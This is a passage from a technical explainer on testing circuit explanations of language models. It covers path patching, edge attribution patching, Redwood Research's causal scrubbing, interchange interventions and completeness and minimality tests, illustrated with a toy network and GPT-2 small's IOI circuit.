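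Errors can also cancel across examples. If the experimenter averages the loss before comparing the two models, prompts on which the patched model does better offset those on which it does worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score has this weakness, because it compares average logit differences. They recommend measures in which errors cannot cancel, such as the average KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is never negative. The proportion explained can also be misleading when the measure is loss. If the model is usually confident and right, swapping the whole input increases the loss so much that even a poor explanation scores close to 100%.

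The results apply only to the data used. A path that contributes nothing on IOI prompts may matter a great deal on other text. But broader data would not reveal B in the toy network, because B's two paths cancel for every value of u. Only a change to A, or to one of B's paths alone, breaks the cancellation.

The choice of new input determines which information the experimenter removes. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added random noise to the input of head 5.6 on the "organization" prompts, the probability that GPT-2 small would continue with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they substituted a different number, the probability stayed at 88.0%. The head may help to recognise that the previous token is a number, regardless of which number it is. Results on the IOI task also depend on the new input. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, head 5.5 ranks second with the three-name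 prompt, but all four induction heads drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads if the new prompt only swaps the two names.

Finally, the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of twelve heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP layer or skip it. That makes 26 choices per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through its 12 layers, even without distinguishing between token positions. The experimenter can't test them all and has to choose which ones to try.

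### Recent uses and faster searches

Many researchers still start from the logits. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) used the four passes to trace how a model that ranks search results matches the words in a query. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tried every head as a sender to the logits in models including LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found a few important heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Starting from the logits favours late heads, as direct logit attribution does.

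The two inputs should have the same number of tokens so that their positions match. Angles such as 0 and 180 degrees can take different numbers of tokens, so the study changed the direction of the last rotation instead of its angle.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tests pairs of heads. It changes a sending head, records how a later head responds, and puts only that response into a fresh run. As its formula is written, the heads in between are free to respond, so the score covers every route between the pair, not just the direct one. This would detect a backup head triggered through other components, but would not identify those components. *HydraHead* (2026) uses path patching to study what individual heads do, then combines different kinds of attention in one model.

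Andersen and colleagues automated the search. Their program starts from the logits, keeps the heads whose effects stand out from the average by a set number of standard deviations, and makes those heads the next receivers. Before path patching, it prunes heads that look irrelevant. Pruning removed 56% of the candidates on average and made the search about 60% to 93% faster on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Part of the pruning score depends on how much a head's activations differ between the two inputs. A silent backup's activations don't differ, so pruning may discard it.

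Another approach is to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once. ACDC, an earlier automated method, needs a separate run for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching, from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), uses gradients instead:

score = (sender's new output − sender's original output) · (gradient of the result with respect to the receiver's input)

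This treats the network as if it were linear between the two inputs, so the estimates can be rough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on the documentation task they explained only about 27% of the variance in the effects of actual patching. They still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, because finding a circuit depends more on ranking the connections correctly than on estimating the exact sizes of their effects. The method fails completely if the experimenter measures the result by KL divergence from the original model. Before any change, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero too.

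The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes several refinements of these estimates. One, from *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), gives each head separate query, key and value connections for each token position. An automated search can then distinguish the first "John" from the second, as Wang and colleagues did by hand.

Scoring every connection removes the need to guess that A might be connected to B. As with attribution to single links, the connection from A to B gets a nonzero score in the toy network (here +0.5). Edge attribution patching ranks connections by absolute score, so the positive sign doesn't affect the ranking. But B writes 0 on both inputs, so the connection from B to the output scores 0. A circuit built from the highest-scoring connections would include the link from A to B but not the one from B to the output.

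## How does causal scrubbing test a whole explanation at once?

Path patching tests which routes through a network matter. A full explanation also covers what each part computes, for example that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers the position of the first "John". Causal scrubbing tests both kinds of claim together and gives the whole explanation a single score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in December 2022.

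### A hypothesis as a set of permitted swaps

To test an explanation this way, a researcher has to write down three things:

- a diagram of the network's computation, divided into the pieces that the explanation mentions
- a simpler computation that a person can follow
- a mapping from each step of the simpler computation to a piece of the network

The researcher can redraw the network's diagram, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new diagram gives the same output as the old one on every input.

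The mapping implies that when two inputs give the same value at some step of the simpler computation, the matching piece of the network can take its activation from either input without hurting the network's performance. It doesn't specify how the piece encodes that value. Any piece with no counterpart in the simpler computation is supposed to be irrelevant, so its activation can come from any input. Every hypothesis therefore permits certain activation swaps, and causal scrubbing makes as many of them as it can in a single run.

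Later layers may still depend on an "irrelevant" component's output staying within its usual range, even if that output carries no useful information about the current prompt. Redwood Research prefers resampled outputs to zeros and averages because resampling keeps the output in its usual range while removing its connection with the prompt.

### One pass through the algorithm

Redwood Research illustrates the algorithm with a network that receives three numbers and has pieces labeled P, Q, R and T. The hypothesis is that P checks whether the first number is greater than 3, Q does the same for the second number, and T outputs "true" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and R are irrelevant, even though R also feeds into T.

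The algorithm works backwards from the output. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is "true". One pass could go like this:

1. For T, draw a random input that should also make T answer "true", such as (1, 9, 2).
2. For P, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the first number is greater than 3. It isn't, so (2, 7, 1) will do. P receives the 2 from this input and takes its other two numbers from an unrelated input.
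3. For Q, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 4, 8). Q receives the 4 and takes its other two numbers from another unrelated input.
4. For R, use any input.
5. Run T on these values of P, Q and R, and compare its answer with the correct answer for the reference input.

The experimenter repeats this with new draws and averages the loss. If the hypothesis is right, T still outputs "true", even though it receives nothing from the reference input. If P also depended on the third number, the unrelated third numbers would sometimes change T's output and raise the loss.

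A mathematical appendix, also titled *Causal scrubbing*, proves two properties of this procedure. First, each step of the simpler computation receives the same combinations of values as on ordinary data, in the same proportions. Second, among all the ways of choosing inputs that achieve this, the algorithm's is the most random, so it breaks every correlation that the hypothesis doesn't require.

### Percentage of loss recovered

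The score compares the scrubbed network's average loss with two reference points:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The original loss is the intact network's average loss. The shuffled loss is the same network's average loss when the experimenter randomly reassigns the correct answers among the inputs. A hypothesis scores 100% if the average loss after scrubbing equals the original loss, and 0% if it equals the shuffled loss. Scores can go above 100% or below 0%, so *Causal scrubbing* advises against reading them as true fractions.

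### Why omitted parts cannot compensate

In an ordinary ablation, B responds because the residual stream it reads is missing A's output. In causal scrubbing, a component that the hypothesis omits gets its output from a separate run on another input, where A works normally. That component's input therefore includes A's output, so it has nothing to compensate for.

We assume the toy network's signal u is 1 or −1 equally often, and that the right answer is a positive logit when u is 1 and a negative logit when u is −1. We score hypotheses by the average logit in favour of the right answer, which is easier to work with than the loss. This average is 0.7 in the intact network and 0 when the answers are shuffled. The table gives each component's average contribution to the right answer after scrubbing.

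| What matters under the hypothesis | A | B | E | Total | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 100% |
| A, E and B, which reads the signal and A | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 100% |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 143% |
| A, E and B, which reads only the signal | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 171% |
| B alone, which reads only the signal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 71% |

B writes 0 in every intact run, so a hypothesis that omits it gets the same perfect score as the complete one.

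Compensation can also return if the hypothesis includes B but is wrong about its inputs. In the last two rows, B receives the right signal and A's value from a random input, and it responds to the mismatch as it would to an ablation. The last hypothesis recovers 71% even though it is entirely wrong about the intact network, where B contributes nothing.

Real backups can be easier to notice. Measurements by Gong and colleagues imply that causal scrubbing should reduce GPT-2 small's logit difference by roughly a fifth if the hypothesis omits the backup name movers. But scrubbing would not show how much more these heads contribute when the name movers are removed.

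Resampling can also keep some backups inactive in an ordinary ablation. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a network trained with dropout that normally uses modules M1 and M2, and uses M3 only when dropout removes M2. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so M2 looks irrelevant. Replacing M2's output with its output on another input leaves M3 off, and the network's performance drops. This works only for backups that respond to a missing output. B responds to any mismatch between A and the signal, so resampling A would activate B.

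### Balanced parentheses

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues first test the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model has three layers with two heads each and was right on 99.99% of the random strings used in the tests. The researchers had already studied it by hand and had an informal account of its algorithm, in which the model reads the string from right to left and tracks the nesting depth. The depth rises at each closing parenthesis and falls at each opening one. The string is balanced if the depth ends at zero (the count test) and never becomes negative (the horizon test).

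Under their first hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass the result of the count test to the output, head 2.1 passes on the result of the horizon test, and everything else that reaches the output is irrelevant. They then changed the hypothesis in steps:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 test the count, head 2.1 tests the horizon | 0.52 | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
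| As above, with the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 specified | 0.55 | 88% |
| As in the second row, with head 2.1 reading a separate result at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| As above, with a corrected measure of depth | 0.68 | 84% |
| Both more detailed accounts combined | 1.22 | 72% |

The change from 88% to 93% came from strings such as ")(()", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but starts with a closing one. Chan and colleagues point out that the 88% alone would not have revealed the mistake. The two versions of the count test agree on most strings, so using the false version lowers the percentage only slightly.

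Under the third hypothesis, the count comes from head 0.0, which is supposed to compute the proportion of open parentheses. Although this step is central to the explanation, replacing head 0.0's output along that route with its output on a random string lowered the score only from 88% to 84%.

Describing head 2.1 in detail lowered the score more. The scrubbed network gives this head a separate input for every position, up to 42 in all, and a false alarm at any of them can make the head's output indicate an unbalanced string. Small errors in the account of each position therefore add up. Some of the error arose because head 0.0 also attends slightly to earlier parentheses. Correcting the measure of depth for this raised the score from 77% to 84%.

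The final 72% overstates how good the explanation is, because shuffling the answers of such a confident model raises its loss to 4.30. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, which would count as recovering 87% on the same scale. The researchers conceded that their final scrubbed model, with a loss of 1.22, does worse than this constant guess. They argued that its output is still informative, because the model is overconfident and recalibrating it would probably beat the constant guess. Its accuracy of 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", supports this argument.

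### Induction heads

The second application, in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, examines induction heads 1.5 and 1.6 in a model with the same layout as the one in the path-patching study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The data are narrower and include only positions where the current token is one after which induction often helps.

These percentages are also on a different scale from the scores for the parentheses, so the two are not comparable. The intact model had a loss of 0.160 at these positions, which rose to 0.213 when the two heads received an unrelated text. A score of 0% corresponds to a loss of 0.213, so the percentages measure how well a hypothesis explains the two heads, not the whole model.

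In the standard explanation, the queries and values come straight from the tokens, and the keys come from a previous-token head. The researchers scrubbed each kind of input separately and then all of them together:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
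| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces that with a specific claim about three of these heads in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one above it, despite its lower score, because leaving four heads intact raises the score without explaining what they do. On inspection, three of these heads mostly attend to other copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy of a token carries the same information as the token itself, so the heads' output should be nearly the same as if they attended only to the current position. The last hypothesis keeps the part of their output that comes from the current position and resamples the rest, which lowers the score by only five percentage points.

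Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later described the work's main result as negative. In a comment on the Redwood Research post, Shlegeris wrote that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and that the team's results on the IOI task were mediocre.

### False hypotheses that score well

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried the method on small programs whose workings they knew. It did well on a program that added four digits in a fixed order. They tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the correct one had no error after scrubbing. Hypotheses that got more of the order wrong had larger errors.

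Another program was supposed to output 1 when exactly one of two bits was 1. It returned the first bit, so it was wrong on half of the inputs. The hypothesis being tested was that it returned the second bit, which is false. Under this hypothesis the first bit is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random. This corrects a wrong answer as often as it spoils a right one, so the average error stays at 0.5 and the hypothesis scores 100%.

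Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the loss on individual examples, which Redwood Research had also begun to do. The program is always right on the input 00, but only half the time after scrubbing. They add that such cancellation is more likely when a model does its task badly, so it should be less of a problem on the IOI task, which GPT-2 small almost always gets right. Checking individual examples would not reveal B in the toy network, because omitting B changes nothing on any example.

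A false hypothesis can even make the scrubbed model perform better than the original. In an example from *Causal scrubbing*, a model has to guess one bit of a code that it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know", for 0 points, in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points. The false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Half the time, scrubbing then replaces a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct for the hard round. The average rises to about 2.6 points because the choice of swaps supplies the correct answers.

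The parentheses experiments contain a milder case. Chan and colleagues split head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and drew each term from a different string. The hypothesis was now stricter, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. They believe the separate draws partly averaged out the false alarms, and they did not count the higher score as an improvement.

Omitting components that oppose the answer also inflates the score, as the 143% for "A alone" shows. This surplus can hide a gap in the hypothesis. In the toy network, a hypothesis that captured only 70% of A's signal and omitted E would score 100%. The same can happen in a larger network, and Redwood Research gives the negative name movers on the IOI task as a real example of parts whose omission could have this effect.

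Other false hypotheses pass because the dataset lacks the inputs needed to refute them. If two features always occur together, the swaps are the same whichever one the researcher names. The method also allows a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same value at a step, which is awkward for continuous quantities. If no other input has that value, the input can be swapped only with itself, which tests nothing.

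A hypothesis can also pass because it specifies very little. The hypothesis that the whole model computes whether a string is balanced, with no intermediate steps, scores 100% on the parentheses task. Scheurer and colleagues describe a program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y for two positive numbers. The hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y passes, since the two checks always agree. Causal scrubbing tests intermediate steps only if the researcher includes them in the hypothesis, so a score means little unless the reader knows how detailed the hypothesis was.

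### The authors' replies

A reader of the appendix suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's, instead of their average losses. This would catch the program that returns the first bit. The authors replied that an explanation would then also have to reproduce random noise in the model's outputs, which may have nothing to do with why the model does well.

They added that a hypothesis can match the model's outputs and still be incomplete. Suppose a model sums three components that compute sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x). A hypothesis that includes only one of the positive components gives exactly the right output but misses the other two, which cancel. They compared this with the name movers and their backups on the IOI task.

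They also reply more generally that explanations of networks, unlike mathematical proofs, are open to revision, and that a test which rejected every false explanation would probably take too much computation. They propose letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis, which would forbid some of the swaps it had allowed. If the added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis omitted something important. In the parentheses experiment, the adversary would require all the terms at one position to come from the same string, and the score would return to 77%. The proposal is incomplete because they do not know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways.

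An adversary that forbids some of the swaps could not reveal that the hypothesis wrongly omits B. Causal scrubbing already takes B's output from intact runs under this hypothesis, and forbidding swaps only narrows the choice of runs. B's output is 0 in all of them.

### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions also replace activations with those from other inputs, but the output may change. The experimenter makes the same replacement in the network and in the simpler computation, then checks whether both outputs change in the same way. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the behaviour intact, and it never uses the simpler computation's output.

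This difference exposes the backup in the toy network. Suppose the explanation is that A carries the signal and the logit is 0.7 × A. With u = 1, the experimenter sets A to −1, its value on another input. The explanation predicts a logit of −0.7. In the network, B responds by writing 0.5 × (1 − (−1)) = 1, and E writes 0.3, so the logit is −1 + 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. The prediction has the wrong sign because the explanation omits B, even though causal scrubbing gave an explanation with the same omission a perfect score.

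An interchange intervention reveals B because it lets B respond, so it would be a poor way to measure A's own contribution. Causal scrubbing prevents that response. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared causal scrubbing with interchange interventions and one other approach, and showed that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

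Interchange interventions come from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. In this theory, path patching is a series of interchange interventions, and causal scrubbing is grouped with ablations. Having a common theory makes the assumptions behind each test easier to compare, but a hypothesis that passes one test can still fail another.

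### Use since 2022

Redwood Research stopped doing interpretability research a few months after publishing the method. Shlegeris says causal scrubbing helped persuade the team that they could not faithfully explain anything beyond toy models. In a separate comment, Shlegeris regretted thinking the scores were easy to interpret. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but lower scores left it unclear whether the explanation was mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that cause the model to make mistakes.

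Shlegeris also suggested that few others had adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to use it. It can also be slow, because the algorithm visits a piece of the network once for every path from that piece to the output. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models. For example, an explanation of how one such model does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

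Recent surveys still recommend causal scrubbing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it with interchange interventions as two popular ways to check a circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as a generalised ablation study that needs fewer interventions than other methods because the hypothesis limits which ones to make. It does need fewer separate experiments, but each run may combine dozens of swaps.

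Evidence that researchers use causal scrubbing is harder to find. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which develops statistical guarantees for causal claims about networks, cites the method. *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* describes a circuit-auditing tool that can run causal scrubbing, but all its numerical results come from activation patching. The method's largest practical influence may be indirect, through ACDC, the automated search for circuits. One of ACDC's authors has said that causal scrubbing inspired it. ACDC searches for the connections that matter, and the researcher must still work out what they compute.

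## How do completeness tests show that a circuit is missing its backups?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components or connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. This claim is simpler than the hypotheses that causal scrubbing tests. To test it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the circuit still matches the full model. This match is called the circuit's faithfulness.

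A faithful circuit can omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel and feed an OR. Either one is enough for the right output, so C₁ alone gets a perfect faithfulness score even though the model also uses C₂. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria: completeness, which tests for missing parts, and minimality, which tests for superfluous ones.

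### Removing the same parts from both

Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the average when only circuit C is running. Faithfulness compares these two numbers. To test completeness, the experimenter also removes a set K of the circuit's own parts from both the circuit and the model, then compares what is left:

incompleteness score = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

C∖K means C without K. A circuit is complete if the score is small for every subset K. In the OR example, setting K = C₁ leaves the circuit empty, while the model still has C₂ and gives the right output.

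The toy network works the same way. Suppose a researcher proposes the circuit {A, E}, and ablation sets a component's output to 0:

| Removed from both (K) | Circuit {A, E} | Full network | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing A shows that something outside it can supply 0.5. Causal scrubbing gave the same omission a perfect score because it took B's output from intact runs. Here B responds in the full network but stays ablated in the circuit, so their outputs differ. The researcher only needs to try removing A and doesn't have to suspect B beforehand.

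A missing eraser shows up under different removals than a missing backup. Before anything is removed, the circuit {A, B} gives 1.0, while the full network gives 0.7. After A is removed, both give 0.5 because the eraser, E, has nothing left to cancel.

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it contains all the nodes the model uses for the task. Their test is stricter than that description, because a circuit must include B to pass even though B does nothing in the intact network.

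### When is a part superfluous?

The full model is trivially faithful and complete, so researchers also want circuits to be small. This can conflict with completeness because removing the backup B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who discards every part that makes no difference by itself will discard B.

Wang and colleagues avoid the conflict by allowing other removals first. The minimality score of a part v is

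minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

and v belongs in the circuit if at least one K gives a high score. With K = {A}, removing B lowers the logit from 0.5 to 0, so B passes.

The conflict returns when researchers measure minimality by counting parts, as many automated searches do. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort connections into AND gates, which need all their inputs, OR gates, which need any one, and adders, which sum them. They prove that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every input to the AND gates and adders but only one input to each OR gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to drop backups.

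Checking parts one at a time can also make a circuit look minimal when it could be smaller. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit may fail when any single part is removed, yet still work when several are removed together. For example, if one head adds 0.4 to the logit and another subtracts 0.4, removing either changes the output, but removing both does not.

### The IOI circuit under all three criteria

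Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by mean-ablating all other heads, using averages from the sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. Because they left every MLP layer running in both the circuit and the model, the test couldn't show whether any MLP layer is unnecessary, and an eraser like E would count as part of every circuit.

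To test completeness, "Interpretability in the Wild" chose the set of removed heads, K, in three ways, because the circuit's 26 heads have roughly 67 million subsets, too many to try. Two of these ways, taking ten random subsets and removing one whole class of heads at a time, gave small incompleteness scores. When K was the three name movers, for instance, the circuit still had its eight backups, which could respond as they do in the full model.

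The third method was a greedy search. It starts with an empty K, draws ten random heads from the rest of the circuit, adds the most damaging one to K and repeats. This produced incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the 87% for faithfulness is a coincidence.) The main text describes each step as maximising the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. If the experiment used the printed algorithm, a search that maximised the incompleteness score directly might find even larger gaps.

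The sets found this way mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Another contains negative name mover 10.7, an induction head and both previous-token heads. It includes none of the three name movers, so missing backups for them are unlikely to explain it. The heads that help detect the repeated name may have substitutes outside the circuit.

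All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some only barely. Most of the backups mattered only after the name movers and other backups had been removed. Under those conditions, removing head 11.2 lowered the logit difference from 1.37 to 0.95. The weakest two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, each changed it by 0.04, about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit with no backups or negative name movers and fewer heads that detect repetition. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the full 26-head circuit. One likely reason is that its omissions offset each other. Removing the negative name movers from the full circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, while leaving out useful heads lowers it.

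The easier completeness tests showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. After random or class-by-class removals, the model kept much more of its logit difference than the circuit did, just as the toy network keeps 0.5 without A. But greedy search, the hardest test, found similarly large scores for both circuits, so it did not distinguish the better circuit from the worse one.

Gong and colleagues later tested the case that matters most for backups, where K is the three name movers. They removed K from both the circuit and the model and compared how far the logit difference fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups and by 0.30 when it included the eight documented backups. Adding eight random heads instead gave a difference of about 0.50.

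The lowest score, 0.18, came from eight heads chosen because removing them did the most damage once the name movers were gone. But removing those heads along with the name movers changed the model's output quite differently from removing the documented backups. A low score for one K can therefore come from adding the wrong heads.

Later studies often test completeness by removing one class of heads at a time. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a model learns from its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing either of two classes of heads made both the circuit and the model return to ordinary addition, answering 3 + 3 with 6. This is good evidence that the circuit isn't missing any large component tied to those classes, but the IOI circuit passed the same kind of test before greedy search found its gaps.

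### Removing the whole circuit

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that random sampling of subsets is too unreliable. They remove the entire circuit instead and check whether the model fails. This version is now common, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores it as

completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the result with everything ablated. Despite the name, a perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing useful should remain without it.

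In the toy network, this test detects the backup. Removing {A, E} leaves B writing 0.5, so the score is 0.5/0.7, or 71%. But suppose an earlier component D supplies the signal u to both A and B, and the proposed circuit is {D, A, E}. Removing all three cuts off the signal, so B writes 0 and the circuit gets a perfect score. Removing only A would still reveal the gap between 0 and 0.5.

The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit are like D, because the name movers depend on them and the backups probably do too. The naive circuit includes all four S-inhibition heads, so removing the whole circuit might not reveal its missing backups. Chen and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of gates. A circuit can pass with only one input to each AND gate, because losing one input is enough to turn the gate off.

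The model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied six tasks in five models and compared removing a task's own circuit with removing the circuits of other tasks. When the circuits consisted of heads and MLP layers, the difference in lost accuracy averaged 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit still did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size. These circuits evidently contain important components, but largely the same ones for every task. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

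*Query Circuits* (2025) found that the test also distinguishes poorly between discovery methods. The methods produced circuits that differed in faithfulness, but the model failed almost uniformly whichever circuit was removed.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes a stricter completeness test, which checks whether the model's scores without the circuit are statistically independent of its original scores. If they aren't, the rest of the model still has information relevant to the task. The IOI circuit failed this test, while a circuit for induction passed.

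The IOI circuit also failed the other two tests that Shi and colleagues designed. One checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The other checks whether removing each connection in the circuit matters more than removing one from a randomly added path. The second test removes connections one at a time, so it may reject the connections to backups for the same reason that B looks superfluous in the toy network.

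### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% for the IOI circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small variations and got results from below 0% to above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating heads at every position gave lower scores than ablating them only where the circuit doesn't use them. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. At the positions the circuit specifies, the median for connections was well over 100%, even though this version of the test best matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit.

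The result also depends on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took a percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt before averaging gives a higher figure and shows how much prompts vary, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. Averages over the three-name sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that supply it.

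They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built to run a known program. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the connection is unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information. Three automated searches had seemed to miss part of the circuit because earlier researchers had searched with resample ablation and checked the results against the zero-ablation circuit. All three searches performed perfectly when the circuit used for checking was based on the same type of ablation as the search.

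Researchers disagree about which ablation to use. Yu and colleagues prefer zero ablation because other replacement values can retain information about the input. Under zero ablation, circuits found by patching performed close to chance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, which produced much more complete circuits than activation patching. Good scores were easier to achieve with patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection.

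Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, retested the hand-built IOI circuit alongside circuits from automated searches:

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (26 heads) | 96% | 64% | 91% |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 117% | 89% | 87% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 connections) | 149% | 100% | 97% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the original 87%, because Zhang and colleagues subtract the model's score with everything ablated. Which circuit looks best depends on the type of ablation. The hand-built circuit is closest to 100% under mean ablation and furthest from it under resample ablation.

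Omitting parts that oppose the behavior can push a circuit's score above 100%, as in causal scrubbing. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a 189-head circuit that outperformed the intact model when run alone. An earlier 79-head version had kept only about 60% of the model's margin. The paper explains that the late heads outside the circuit, on balance, reduce the margin.

Incompleteness scores also depend on the ablation method. For the circuit {A, E}, removing A by setting it to 0 gives a score of 0.5. If the ablation instead uses values from an input with u = −1, as in the interchange intervention, the circuit outputs −0.7 and the full network outputs 0.3, so the score doubles to 1.0.

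### A missing backup or an unnatural state?

A high incompleteness score doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit lacks a backup. When only the IOI circuit is running, 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are fixed at their averages, and removing K adds to that number. The remaining heads then receive a combination of values that no prompt produces, which can cause the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Spoofing may affect the full model less, because only K is removed from it. The circuit and the full model could therefore score differently even if the model has no backup for K.

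The hand-built circuit's faithfulness is 64% with resampled values but 91% with optimal constants, which carry no information about the prompt. Much of the shortfall under resampling therefore probably comes from misleading replacement values, although the two percentages use slightly different baselines.

The absolute value in the formula hides the direction of the gap, which is a partial clue. After the removal, the model does better than a circuit that is missing a backup, and usually worse than one that is missing an eraser. But a circuit disrupted by unnatural inputs would also do worse than the model, so the direction alone can't identify a missing backup.

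Freezing is a more direct check, as it was for the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. In the toy network, removing A while freezing B at 0 lowers the full network's logit to 0, the same as the circuit's, so B accounts for the whole gap.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether any similar disturbance would make the backups matter more. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them damaged performance and changed the output. When they removed these sets, a documented backup gained more importance than a randomly chosen other head only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 94% when they removed the name movers. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

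In their true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues also disturbed the model by altering its weights instead of setting neurons to chosen values, and the same later components responded. This makes it less likely that the response is a side effect of one kind of ablation. There are no comparable controls for the sets that greedy search found in the IOI circuit, so the score of 3.09 could reflect missing substitutes, unnatural inputs or both.

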